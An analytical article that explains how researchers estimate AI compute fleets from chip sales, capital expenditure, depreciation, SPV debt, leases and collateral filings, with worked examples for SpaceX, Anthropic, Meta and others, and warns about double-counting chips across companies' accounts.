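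Analysts have published estimates of individual companies' shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, mostly for 2024. These average 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI adjusted the shares for 2025 to be consistent with Nvidia's statements and the growth in each company's capital spending. It kept Microsoft at 21%, raised Meta to about 13% and Amazon and Google to about 9% each, and put Oracle at 7–8%. These figures are reasonable, but they rely heavily on judgement.

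The largest buyers also pay less. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, a dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

> (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. This correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about the shares.

A 7–8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Stargate Abilene, Oracle's largest project, had about 250,000 installed by September. That leaves about half for the rest of Oracle's cloud business, which is plausible, but an estimate of 400,000 or 700,000 would have been plausible too.

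Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that these totals include chips that joint ventures and SPVs partly own. The totals can therefore differ from the assets in a company's own accounts, which the other two methods start from.

### From chip to server to cluster

Capital expenditure and depreciation figures cover whole systems, so the chip's price has to be scaled up to match. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) multiplies it by about 1.64 to get the cost of a complete server, then by about 1.23 to include the network that joins servers into a cluster. At a chip price of $25,000, the cost per chip is about $41,000 for the server and about $50,000 with the network included.

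More recent prices suggest a lower ratio of server price to chip price. In 2023 SemiAnalysis priced the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000 and the whole server at about $270,000, a ratio of 1.4. It puts a GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Huang had said that a B200 alone would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so the ratio is about 1.3. The server and rack prices already include some internal networking, so multiplying them by the full 1.23 may count part of it twice.

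Costs per gigawatt offer another check. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, describes a first cluster at Colossus II with about 110,000 GB200s and about 210 megawatts of compute power.

| Basis | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| GB200 racks alone, at SemiAnalysis's prices | $23–26 billion |
| The same racks × 1.23 for networking | $28–32 billion |
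| B200 price × 1.64 × 1.23 | $32–42 billion |
| CoreWeave's plans for 2026 | $35–41 billion |

The last row divides CoreWeave's planned 2026 spending of $30 billion to $35 billion by the roughly 850 megawatts it planned to add. The result agrees best with the older multipliers, but the comparison is rough because the budget probably includes other equipment and some chips for 2027, and because CoreWeave is buying newer, more expensive GPUs. Doubling the chip price still seems a fair rule of thumb for the total outlay, even though 1.64 looks too high for the server alone.

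### From capital expenditure to chips bought

A buyer's capital expenditure gives a count directly:

> chips bought = capital expenditure × AI share × chip share ÷ unit price

The chip share and the unit price must cover the same equipment. If the price is for a networked server, the share must also be for spending on networked servers.

Companies usually disclose only their total capital spending. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and Microsoft about $110 billion, but neither reported how much went on AI or on chips. Amazon's AI share is even harder to guess because its spending includes warehouses, and Google's Nvidia share is harder to guess because its spending includes data centres full of TPUs. The chip share also depends on who owns the building. Oracle leases its data centres, and its executives have said that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, so a dollar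 of Oracle's spending should buy more chips than a dollar of Meta's.

Epoch AI uses capital expenditure mainly to check its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so a 13% share for Meta is $26 billion, or 36% of Meta's capital expenditure, and a 21% share for Microsoft is $42 billion, or 38% of Microsoft's. Both percentages are plausible for companies whose spending growth came mostly from AI. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, the fraction of its capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely. A separate calculation starting from capital expenditure gave shares of 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, each about 15% below the figure Epoch AI adopted.

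SpaceX is an easier case because it reports its AI business as a separate segment and the number of chips at its main sites is fairly well known. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts its 2025 capital expenditure on AI data centres and GPU clusters at $12.7 billion. If three-quarters of this paid for networked servers at about $57,000 per GPU (the GB200 rack price with networking added), SpaceX bought about 167,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's timeline shows about 173,000 coming online that year: the last 33,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus, and 110,000 GB200s at Colossus II. The close match is partly luck, since the three-quarters share is a guess. A 60% share would have given 134,000 GPUs, and an 85% share 189,000.

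Unpaid bills also cause errors, because the cash flow statement counts equipment as capital expenditure only when the company pays for it. At the end of 2025 SpaceX had received $7.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Its cash purchases of $20.7 billion therefore understate what it acquired by about $4.6 billion. Some of that was for rockets and satellites, but the new GPUs for Colossus II may well account for a large part.

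### From depreciation to chips in service

Most companies depreciate servers in equal yearly amounts over an assumed useful life. Reversing this gives the original cost, and dividing by the price gives the number of chips:

> chips in service = annual depreciation × useful life ÷ cost per chip

Large companies usually disclose useful life and total depreciation but seldom report GPUs separately. SpaceX partly did so in its prospectus, which attributes $1,673 million of the 2025 increase in AI research costs to higher GPU depreciation. Because this figure is an increase, it must be compared with the increase in GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU in service for a year). The table follows Epoch AI's timeline and assumes that the 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus entered service in mid-2025.

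| Chips | GPU-years in 2024 | GPU-years in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 Hoppers, from September 2024 | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| Second 100,000 Hoppers, complete by February 2025 | 11,000 | 98,000 |
| 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus | 0 | 15,000 |
| 110,000 GB200s at Colossus II, from October 2025 | 0 | 28,000 |
| Total | 44,000 | 241,000 |

The increase is 197,000 GPU-years, so each GPU added about $8,500 a year in depreciation. SpaceX states a useful life of five to six years for servers and networking equipment, which implies an original cost of $42,000 to $51,000 per GPU.

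That is more than a server alone would cost. About four-fifths of the added GPU-years came from Hoppers, at roughly $34,000 per GPU in a complete server, and the rest came from Blackwells, at about $47,000. The average server cost is $37,000 per GPU, or about $45,000 with networking. SpaceX puts servers and networking in the same accounting class, so "GPU depreciation" probably includes both. Without knowing the number of chips, someone using the $45,000 figure would have estimated between 186,000 and 223,000 extra GPU-years, a range that contains the 197,000 from the timeline.

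The 2024 figures give a similar result. Depreciation on AI research hardware rose by $321 million that year, when SpaceX's AI business opened its first large cluster. Dividing the increase by 44,000 GPU-years gives $7,300 per GPU per year, or $36,000 to $44,000 over a GPU's life. This is about right for a fleet of only Hoppers.

The calculation fits less well in the first quarter of 2026, when GPU depreciation was $908 million higher than a year earlier, or $3.6 billion at an annual rate. The timeline shows between 146,000 and 256,000 more GPUs in service than in early 2025, depending on when the second cluster at Colossus II started. These GPUs would add only about $3.2 billion a year in depreciation, even assuming that the second cluster ran all quarter, that the GPUs are depreciated over five years, and that the GB200s and GB300s were bought at the highest reported prices.

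SpaceX may have had more chips in service than the timeline includes. The clusters in the timeline add up to about 750 megawatts, but the prospectus lists about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power at the two sites. The difference could power around 125,000 GB300s. SpaceX was also preparing a further phase of at least 220,000, and *SpaceX's IPO filing*, from Morningstar, reports that it spent $7.72 billion on AI in that quarter. But SpaceX could also have started to depreciate some equipment faster, and the prospectus does not give enough detail to tell.

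### Useful life is a choice

A company's managers choose the useful life of its servers, and they can change it without buying or retiring any chips. Servers that cost $10 billion produce $2.5 billion of depreciation a year over four years, $2 billion over five and $1.67 billion over six. One company can therefore report 50% more depreciation than another with an identical fleet.

A change in the servers' assumed life partway through is more confusing. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers, starts depreciating them over five years, and extends their life to six years after the second year. It has $6 billion left to depreciate over four more years, so the annual charge drops from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. Multiplying the new charge by the new life gives $9 billion, and multiplying it by the old life gives $7.5 billion, both below the true cost of $10 billion. A researcher who looked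 only at the depreciation might also conclude that the company had retired a quarter of its chips.

SpaceX's stated range of five to six years already makes the result uncertain by 20%. The company reports that a one-year change in the life of its satellites would have changed its 2025 operating income by about $480 million, but it gives no such figure for servers.

Old chips cause an error in the other direction. Once a server is fully depreciated, its depreciation drops to zero even if it keeps running, so the method gradually stops counting older equipment. This matters little for SpaceX, whose oldest large cluster dates from 2024, but would matter more for Google, which has been buying AI chips for much longer.

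Buildings are a fairly small source of error when estimating chips owned from depreciation. SpaceX depreciates data-centre infrastructure over 20 to 25 years, so a billion dollars of it adds $40 million to $50 million a year, compared with $167 million to $200 million for a billion dollars of servers. Even where a company reports a single depreciation figure for a whole data centre, most of it is likely to come from computing equipment.

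### From chips sold to chips running

Depreciation normally starts when equipment is ready for use, so it tracks chips in service. A chip maker records revenue earlier, often before anyone has assembled the servers. Nvidia's revenue excludes its unsold stock, which was part of the $21 billion of inventory it held at the end of 2025.

There is little direct evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to first use. CoreWeave told investors that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, and its managers said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the building. Epoch AI models CoreWeave's lag as one quarter in the first half of 2025 and 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, by the end of the year. CoreWeave had a strong reason to hurry, since each idle GPU tied up $30,000 or more. For the largest AI developers, Epoch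 AI uses a range of 0.5 to 2 quarters.

A delay of a few months would hardly matter if the stock of chips were stable. When the stock grows by a factor G each year and every chip waits L years, the share that is running is:

> share running = 1 ÷ G<sup>L</sup>

| Lag | Share running if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Share running if it grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 86% | 98% |
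| One quarter | 74% | 96% |
| Two quarters | 55% | 91% |

At the recent rate of growth, a two-quarter lag between sale and use means that almost half of all the chips ever sold are still in warehouses, in transit or waiting for power. Epoch AI's more detailed model gives a median estimate of 69% of Google's chips running at the end of 2025, with a range of 55–88%, and 74% of Meta's. Uncertainty about the lag alone means that Google's running fleet could be about 20% smaller or 28% larger than the median estimate, before dividing it between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

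The lag also varies from chip to chip, so using the typical value for all of them can be misleading. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the others start almost immediately. With 3.3-fold growth, about 54% of the chips would be running. Applying a one-year lag to all of them would give only 30%, because it would leave out the newest chips that are already running.

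Delays in putting chips to use sometimes affect the whole industry. In early 2025 GB200 racks overheated, and many stood unused for months after delivery, so Nvidia's sales overstated the working fleet by more than usual. Such a gap is unlikely to last, because customers eventually stop buying chips they can't switch on. If a chip maker's sales keep growing for several quarters, the chips it sold earlier are probably installed in data centres.

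## From leases, loans and collateral to megawatts and chips

Chip sales and depreciation describe hardware that already exists. Leases and loans come earlier, often before the data center is built, so they are good evidence of how much capacity a developer will have in a year or two. They are also awkward to convert to H100e, because the only figure available for a loan may be a dollar amount. The estimate can then take two conversions, from dollars to megawatts and from megawatts to chips.

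### How an SPV pays for chips or buildings

Lenders have only a few years of Anthropic's accounts to judge whether it will still be paying its bills in 2031. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) lets them lend against a specific lease and the assets it covers rather than against the whole company. The developer signs a long lease for a batch of chips or a building that the SPV will own. The SPV borrows most of the purchase price against that lease, and its owners put in a small amount. The SPV then buys the chips or pays the builders, and the developer's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders can sell the chips or the building. A backstop from a supplier with a longer financial record, such as Broadcom or Google, makes the loan cheaper.

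Debt tied to a single purchase is more useful for estimating capacity than money a company borrows in its own name, which could pay for anything, including salaries.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* explains that a company's role in the purchase determines what it must disclose. A guarantor must state the most it could have to pay, but a seller can report the contract only as part of a total. Google Cloud's total was $462.3 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, including some from TPU sales.

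The documents below, all from 2026, each cover a different part of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Document | Money | Power | Chips | Customer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's April filing | none | 3.5 GW | Google TPUs | Anthropic | from 2027 |
| Apollo's June press release | $35 billion | more than 1 GW | type not given | Anthropic | from mid-2026 |
| Broadcom's June quarterly report | at most $29 billion | none | racks of Broadcom's design | "a customer" | five-year leases |
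| TeraWulf's July filing | about $19 billion | about 401 MW | none | Anthropic | 2027–2028, for 20 years |
| Broadcom's October press release | $63 billion | none | Broadcom accelerators | Anthropic | from 2027 |

### The $34.5 billion TPU lease

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first chip deal in detail. An SPV called AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the lending, puts the capacity at more than 1 gigawatt.

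The debt has three parts, or tranches, which differ in who gets repaid first. Broadcom's backstop covers the two senior tranches, of $6 billion and $24 billion, but not the junior tranche of $4.5 billion. Broadcom's accounts give its own maximum exposure, $29 billion, while the SPV's budget is about $35.3 billion, including roughly $800 million from its owner. Using the $29 billion as the price of the racks would therefore give an estimate 18% too low. Press reports from before the deal closed were closer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the debt at roughly $36 billion, with $25 billion in the largest tranche.

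The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If every megawatt costs the same, that would cover 70% of the capacity, or at least 700 megawatts, and an average stage would cover 60 megawatts or a little more. The amount drawn on a given date is therefore a good measure of deliveries, if anyone discloses it. Broadcom's quarterly reports are a weaker substitute. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive but shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so it will increasingly understate deliveries.

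A researcher could have reasonably estimated the gigawatt from the $35.3 billion alone, using either of two published cost figures. Epoch AI's data centre cost model puts servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which gives 1.36 gigawatts. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) uses $40 million per megawatt for GPU equipment, which gives 0.88 gigawatts.

Estimating from a price per chip is much less accurate. Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, and doubling that to cover servers and networking gives $24,000. At that price, the SPV's budget would buy almost 1.5 million chips, or 3.4 million H100e, which would need more than 3 gigawatts. The most likely reason for the error is that $12,000 is what Google pays its own supplier, whereas the SPV buys finished racks at a price that must include more profit for the sellers. The chips may also belong to a later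 generation.

The announcement of the second deal gives no megawatts, so the same arithmetic is the only way to size it. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks in August about financing chips for Anthropic and others, with Apollo and Blackstone as lenders. When Broadcom announced the deal in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Anthropic was the only customer and Apollo was not among the lead lenders. At the two rates above, $63 billion would buy between 1.6 and 2.4 gigawatts. At the first deal's cost of at most $34.5 million of debt per megawatt, it would buy at least 1.8 gigawatts.

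Broadcom's April filing, by contrast, specifies 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 but, as Tom's Hardware notes, no dollar amounts. The October announcement describes its chips as part of a previously announced agreement with deliveries from 2027, which is presumably this one. If so, the $63 billion pays for roughly half to two-thirds of the 3.5 gigawatts, and Anthropic either has yet to arrange the rest or has done so without disclosing it.

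### The debt on five data centres

Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres for Anthropic, will rent five sites from separate project companies to house the TPUs, and will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI lists the debt and the IT power for each site. The last two columns show what a researcher would have inferred from the debt alone, using the average of $10.6 million per megawatt.

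| Project | Debt | IT power | Debt per MW | Power inferred from debt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | $3.200 billion | 378 MW | $8.5 million | 301 MW | −20% |
| Barber Lake | $1.733 billion | 207 MW | $8.4 million | 163 MW | −21% |
| Abernathy | $1.300 billion | 168 MW | $7.7 million | 122 MW | −27% |
| River Bend | $3.250 billion | 245 MW | $13.3 million | 306 MW | +25% |
| Meridian Arc | $5.700 billion | 430 MW | $13.3 million | 536 MW | +25% |
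| Total | $15.183 billion | 1,428 MW | $10.6 million | 1,428 MW | |

These errors understate how inaccurate the method is, because the average includes the project being predicted. The other four projects alone would have given $9.5 million per megawatt for Meridian Arc, and therefore an estimate of 600 megawatts, which is 40% too high. Using Abernathy alone would have given 737 megawatts, which is 71% too high.

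The projects fall into two groups, one with around $8 million of debt per megawatt and one with $13.3 million, so the average is not representative of either. The gap could come from differences in construction costs or in the share of those costs that lenders cover. In Epoch AI's model, the land, building and power supply cost $12 million per megawatt. At that cost, the debt at the first three sites covers between 64% and 71% of the total, a little below the 70–80% that Van Nieuwerburgh considers normal for such assets. At River Bend and Meridian Arc it would cover 110%. Either those two sites cost more than $12 million per megawatt, or the debt also pays for other things, such as interest during construction. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how much the developer contributed.

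Confusing debt on buildings with debt on chips is a worse mistake. The TPU financing comes to as much as $34.5 million per megawatt, about three times the average for the buildings. Dividing the TPU debt by the building rate would give 3.2 gigawatts instead of 1, and dividing the building debt by the TPU rate would give 440 megawatts instead of 1,428.

Adding the two sets of megawatts would also be wrong, because the buildings will house the TPUs. The locations support this. Augment lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported sites for the chips. Lake Mariner is in New York, Barber Lake and Abernathy are in Texas, and River Bend is in Louisiana. The costs also support it. If the SPV's TPUs fill all five sites, they cost about $24.7 million per megawatt, close to the $26 million in Epoch AI's model, and "more than 1 gigawatt" would mean about 1.4 gigawatts.

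### From megawatts to H100e

If a lease gives IT power and the researcher knows the chip, the conversion is:

> chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

For all chip types, Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for network switches and similar equipment. Server power for a GB200 is 1,833 watts per chip, so IT power is 2,090 watts per chip and a megawatt supports about 478 chips. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports 1,210 H100e. The single-chip rows in the table use the same calculation, and both the inputs and the fleet averages come from Epoch AI.

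| Chip or fleet | IT power per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 690 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 754 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 1,140 |
| Anthropic's fleet, end of 2025 | mixed | 865 |
| Nvidia chips of the kind OpenAI used, end of 2025 | mixed | 945 |
| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | mixed | 1,009 |

The GB300 row assumes the chip has the same 8-bit speed as a GB200. Its improvements are in other areas, so it provides slightly less 8-bit compute per megawatt.

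The fleet averages are somewhat out of date for 2026 because developers have been adding newer chips. The right figure for a building filled with Nvidia Blackwells in 2026 is about 1,150 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt. A fleet that averaged 945 at the end of 2025 and doubled its power during 2026 by adding only Blackwells would now average about 1,060. SpaceX's first cluster at Colossus II, with about 110,000 GB200s on 210 megawatts, is higher still, at 1,325. That is 1,909 watts per chip, only slightly more than the servers need, so SpaceX's figure for "compute power" probably leaves out some of the other equipment.

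At the average efficiency of Google's fleet in 2025, the five Fluidstack sites would hold about 1.44 million H100e, more than the 1.19 million that Anthropic could use at the end of 2025. The 1.44 million figure is probably an underestimate, because the new racks should be more efficient than a fleet that includes several older generations. The same buildings would hold 1.08 million H100e with Trainium2 chips and 1.73 million with GB200s.

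For many leases, the tenant has not yet chosen the chips. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can fill a building it leases now with whichever of them is available on completion. The 401 megawatts it has leased from TeraWulf in Kentucky could hold 302,000 H100e of Trainium2 or 485,000 H100e of GB200, if the figure is IT power. Since the site opens in late 2027, it will probably hold newer chips than either.

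Epoch AI converts facility power to IT power by dividing by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. Apollo did not specify in its announcement whether it was measuring facility power or IT power. If it was facility power, a gigawatt would leave 710 to 830 megawatts for computing equipment.

### Loans against chips and registers of collateral

Dividing a chip-backed loan by the price of a chip gives a rough chip count, but the result depends on how much of the price the lender advanced. If CoreWeave spent all of its $2.6 billion loan facility on GB200s at $57,000 each, including networking, it could buy about 46,000. If it paid a quarter of the price itself, it could buy about 61,000 with the same loan.

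The outstanding balance becomes less useful for estimating the number of chips as the borrower repays the loan. A borrower that repays a five-year loan in equal instalments at 6% interest still owes about 54% of it at the halfway point. All the chips may still be running, but dividing the balance by the price of one chip would miss nearly half of them. The original amount is therefore a better input for an old loan. If a loan is new and the lender pays it out in stages, the amount drawn is better than the limit.

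To protect its claim on equipment, a lender in the United States normally files a public notice, called a UCC (Uniform Commercial Code) financing statement, in the state where the borrower is registered. The lender can file before it has lent anything, so the notice may be an early sign of a deal. The notice lists the borrower, the lender and the collateral, but it need not give the size of the loan or the number and location of the chips. It can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets".

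Finding the right notice is difficult when the borrower is an SPV. A search for notices against Google would miss the TPU racks because Google is not the borrower. A search under Anthropic's name would also miss them, unless the SPV had filed a precautionary notice against Anthropic as its tenant. The researcher needs the SPV's exact legal name, and Epoch AI's article alone uses two versions, "AI XPV Platform" and "AI Hardware XPV". These registers are most useful for finding SPVs and connecting them to lenders, and quantities must come from elsewhere.

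### A rated bond: Meta's Hyperion

When an SPV sells bonds, a credit-rating agency usually reads the leases and guarantees that back them and publishes a summary of the terms. Investors want to know who will pay, for how long and what happens if the tenant leaves, and these details also help date the capacity.

Meta's Hyperion data centre is the largest example from 2025. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, it will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and in October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Meta is the only tenant and has signed up for five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049.

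The $27 billion of debt comes to $13.5 million per megawatt, almost the same as at River Bend and Meridian Arc. Treating the debt as the cost of a complete data centre would badly underestimate the site's capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a complete AI campus, including chips, costs about $41 million per megawatt, so $27 billion would suggest only 660 megawatts. Hyperion's total budget of $15 million per megawatt is close to the paper's $13 million for a building and its power supply, so it evidently excludes the chips. At Epoch AI's rate, filling the site with chips would cost another $52 billion, which should appear later in Meta's capital expenditure or in the accounts of another SPV.

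The high rating is also weak evidence that the site will open in 2029, and weaker evidence that Meta will want all 2 gigawatts in 2035, because the lenders are relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay. Meta can give up part or all of the campus at the end of each four-year lease. The owners would then sell the asset, and Meta would have to make up any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg, compares this guarantee to Broadcom's in the TPU deal. Morgan Stanley arranged both. Broadcom's A1 and A2 lenders are likewise relying on Broadcom as much as on Anthropic's demand for chips.

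### Commitments in the notes to the accounts

Under American accounting rules, a lease generally reaches the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant gets access to the asset. Until then, it appears in a note on leases that have been signed but have not begun. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a count by the rating agency Moody's that found the largest cloud companies had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion, more than two-thirds, was not on their balance sheets. Even the notes can be incomplete. Meta's balance sheet shows neither Hyperion's later leases nor the guarantee.

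For Anthropic, this note changed more than almost any other figure in the first half of 2026. Leases that had not begun rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion in six months, according to Global Data Center Hub, and will start between 2026 and 2028. The note combines leases on buildings with leases on chips, which have very different lengths and prices. Two of the deals above give a rough idea of what the total could mean:

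- TeraWulf's lease costs about $19 billion for 401 megawatts, or $47 million per megawatt over 20 years.
- If the rent on the TPUs repays the whole $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest, it comes to $8.2 billion a year, or at most $41 million per megawatt over the lease.

If every megawatt in the note has both a building lease and a chip lease, $321.4 billion covers about 3.6 gigawatts. It covers 6.8 gigawatts if the note consists entirely of building leases, and 7.8 if it consists entirely of chip leases. A mixture of buildings that don't have chips yet and chips that will go into other companies' buildings would fall within this range. These figures are very rough because each rate comes from a single deal, but they show that the note represents several times the 1.4 gigawatts Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

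The same two deals show why the formula for cloud bills shouldn't be used on lease payments. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the TPU rent of $8.2 billion a year would imply about 700,000 H100e, but a gigawatt of TPUs provides about a million. The rent covers only the chips, while a cloud price also includes the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit. Adding TeraWulf's rent of $2.4 million per megawatt per year gives a total of about $10.6 million per megawatt per year before electricity. At the 2025 cloud price, a megawatt of TPUs would cost $11.8 million a year. The two totals are reasonably close, given that the leases are for different sites.

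Purchase commitments are totalled separately and rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion over the same six months. This total partly overlaps with the other measures in the prospectus, so Global Data Center Hub warns against adding them up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a combined figure that Anthropic has since published in its amendment of 10 November. The amendment also gives part of the payment schedule that was missing in October. Only $70.7 billion, or 8% of the combined total, is due in the year to September 2027, and about half is due before the end of 2030.

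That $70.7 billion is the most useful part for estimating near-term capacity. It is about three times Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, but it may not buy three times as many chips, because prices have risen and some of the money will pay for buildings before their chips arrive.

Sellers report their side of these commitments as contracted future revenue. CoreWeave's $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 is easier to interpret than Google's $462.3 billion because CoreWeave does little except rent out computing capacity. Even so, the figure doesn't show when the revenue is expected unless the company also gives a schedule. Dividing it by the 3.1 gigawatts that CoreWeave had under contract would be a mistake, because the revenue comes from contracts with customers, while the gigawatts come from contracts for sites and power. CoreWeave can secure a site before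 it has a customer for it.

### From announcement to operation

A single project can produce a record at each of five stages, and headlines often treat them as interchangeable.

| Stage | Example | Why the next stage may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Broadcom's plan to finance more than 20 GW for AI developers by 2028 | Most of it has no lender or tenant yet |
| Committed | $63 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027 | Lenders release money only on conditions, and delivery may slip |
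| Funded | $24 billion of TPU debt that lenders expect to pay out by summer 2027 | Racks can arrive before their building is ready |
| Built | A building at Lake Mariner once Fluidstack starts to pay rent | The building may still be waiting for chips |
| Operating | CoreWeave's 850 MW at the end of 2025 | The chips may be serving any of several customers |

The gap between announcement and commitment is the hardest to predict. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt for the TPUs and the five data centres, so the announcement had turned out to be a good guide. Broadcom's 20-gigawatt plan is much further from completion. The two SPVs for Anthropic account for perhaps 3 or 4 gigawatts of it, if the second is part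 of the plan.

Commitments can also be conditional. Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of Broadcom's April filing. A researcher who includes all 3.5 gigawatts in a forecast is therefore assuming that this success will continue.

"Funded" means different things for chips and for buildings. The TPU lenders pay as racks arrive, so the amount drawn is evidence of how much hardware has been delivered. The lenders to the five data centres provided their money before construction began, so the full $15.2 billion could be in place before anything was built at a site. Construction can also stop after it starts, and Epoch AI's satellite images show that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

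Rent is better evidence that a building exists. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it receives it, so TeraWulf's rental income should rise in steps as the site opens. Google's guarantee of each lease takes effect on the same schedule. Neither event shows that Anthropic has switched on any TPUs. To judge whether it has, a researcher could compare the dates with the draws on the TPU debt. If the rent has started and the lenders have paid for enough racks to fill the building, the chips are probably running or will be within a few months.

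## Working out who uses the capacity

An analyst can know that a site's chips are running without knowing who is using them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus, which SpaceX had until then presumably kept for its own AI lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The chips stayed in place, and Nvidia's past sales, SpaceX's depreciation and satellite images of the site would have looked the same before and after, even though the use of about 280,000 H100e passed from one developer to another.

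Sellers' accounts and the data centres make chips fairly easy to find, but the user may appear only in a private contract or an internal budget. There can also be several companies between the owner and the user. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. A neocloud's accounts would show Microsoft as the customer even if the chips were running someone else's model.

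The buyer's identity may not help much either. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer supplied 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year (about $48 billion) and another supplied 14% (about $30 billion). But direct customers include firms that assemble servers for others, so these two may not use the chips themselves.

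### One chip in four sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud company sets up an SPV to buy 10,000 GB200s. The SPV borrows 80% of the cost, and the cloud company rents the chips to a developer. Using the 2025 prices above, an analyst could count the same chips from four sets of accounts.

| Company | Amount in its accounts | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $370 million of revenue | ÷ $37,000 per chip | 10,000 chips |
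| SPV | $456 million of debt | ÷ 80% ÷ $57,000 per networked chip | 10,000 chips |
| Cloud company | $570 million of equipment | ÷ $57,000 per networked chip | 10,000 chips |
| Developer | $289 million a year of compute expense | ÷ ($3.30 × 8,760 hours) | 10,000 chips |

Each of these estimates is correct, but adding them gives 40,000 chips because it counts the same chips more than once. Chips should therefore be counted at only one link of the chain, with the other links used as checks. Chip makers' sales are suited to estimating the world's total stock, owners' accounts to estimating who owns it, and developers' expenses to estimating who uses it.

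When a developer belongs to the company that owns the chips, estimates of its use often have to start from the owner's whole fleet and subtract whatever the owner rents out. Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's fleet at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026 and subtracts Colossus, which leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. But Anthropic also rents part of Colossus II. If the 325,000 GPUs it rents are about 516,000 H100e, as estimated earlier, SpaceXAI had only about 900,000 left. Google's contract takes about another 280,000 from October, and Reflection AI's takes perhaps 46,000. Adding SpaceX's whole fleet to those of its three customers would therefore count more than 800,000 H100e twice.

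The same chips can also appear on two companies' balance sheets. Once a long lease begins, the tenant generally lists the right to use the equipment, and the owner may still list the equipment itself. This will matter more for Anthropic as it changes how it gets compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a "hybrid" approach in which Anthropic takes on the cost of equipping data centres that other companies run. Forlini reports that rent under this programme, called Anthropic Direct, comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Researchers will miss these chips if they count only Anthropic's cloud bills, and will count them twice if they add the SPVs' chips to Anthropic's leased assets.

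### Unnamed customers

American companies must disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name the customer. These notes on customer concentration can show roughly how much a large customer spends, and any customer left out of them should account for less than 10% of revenue.

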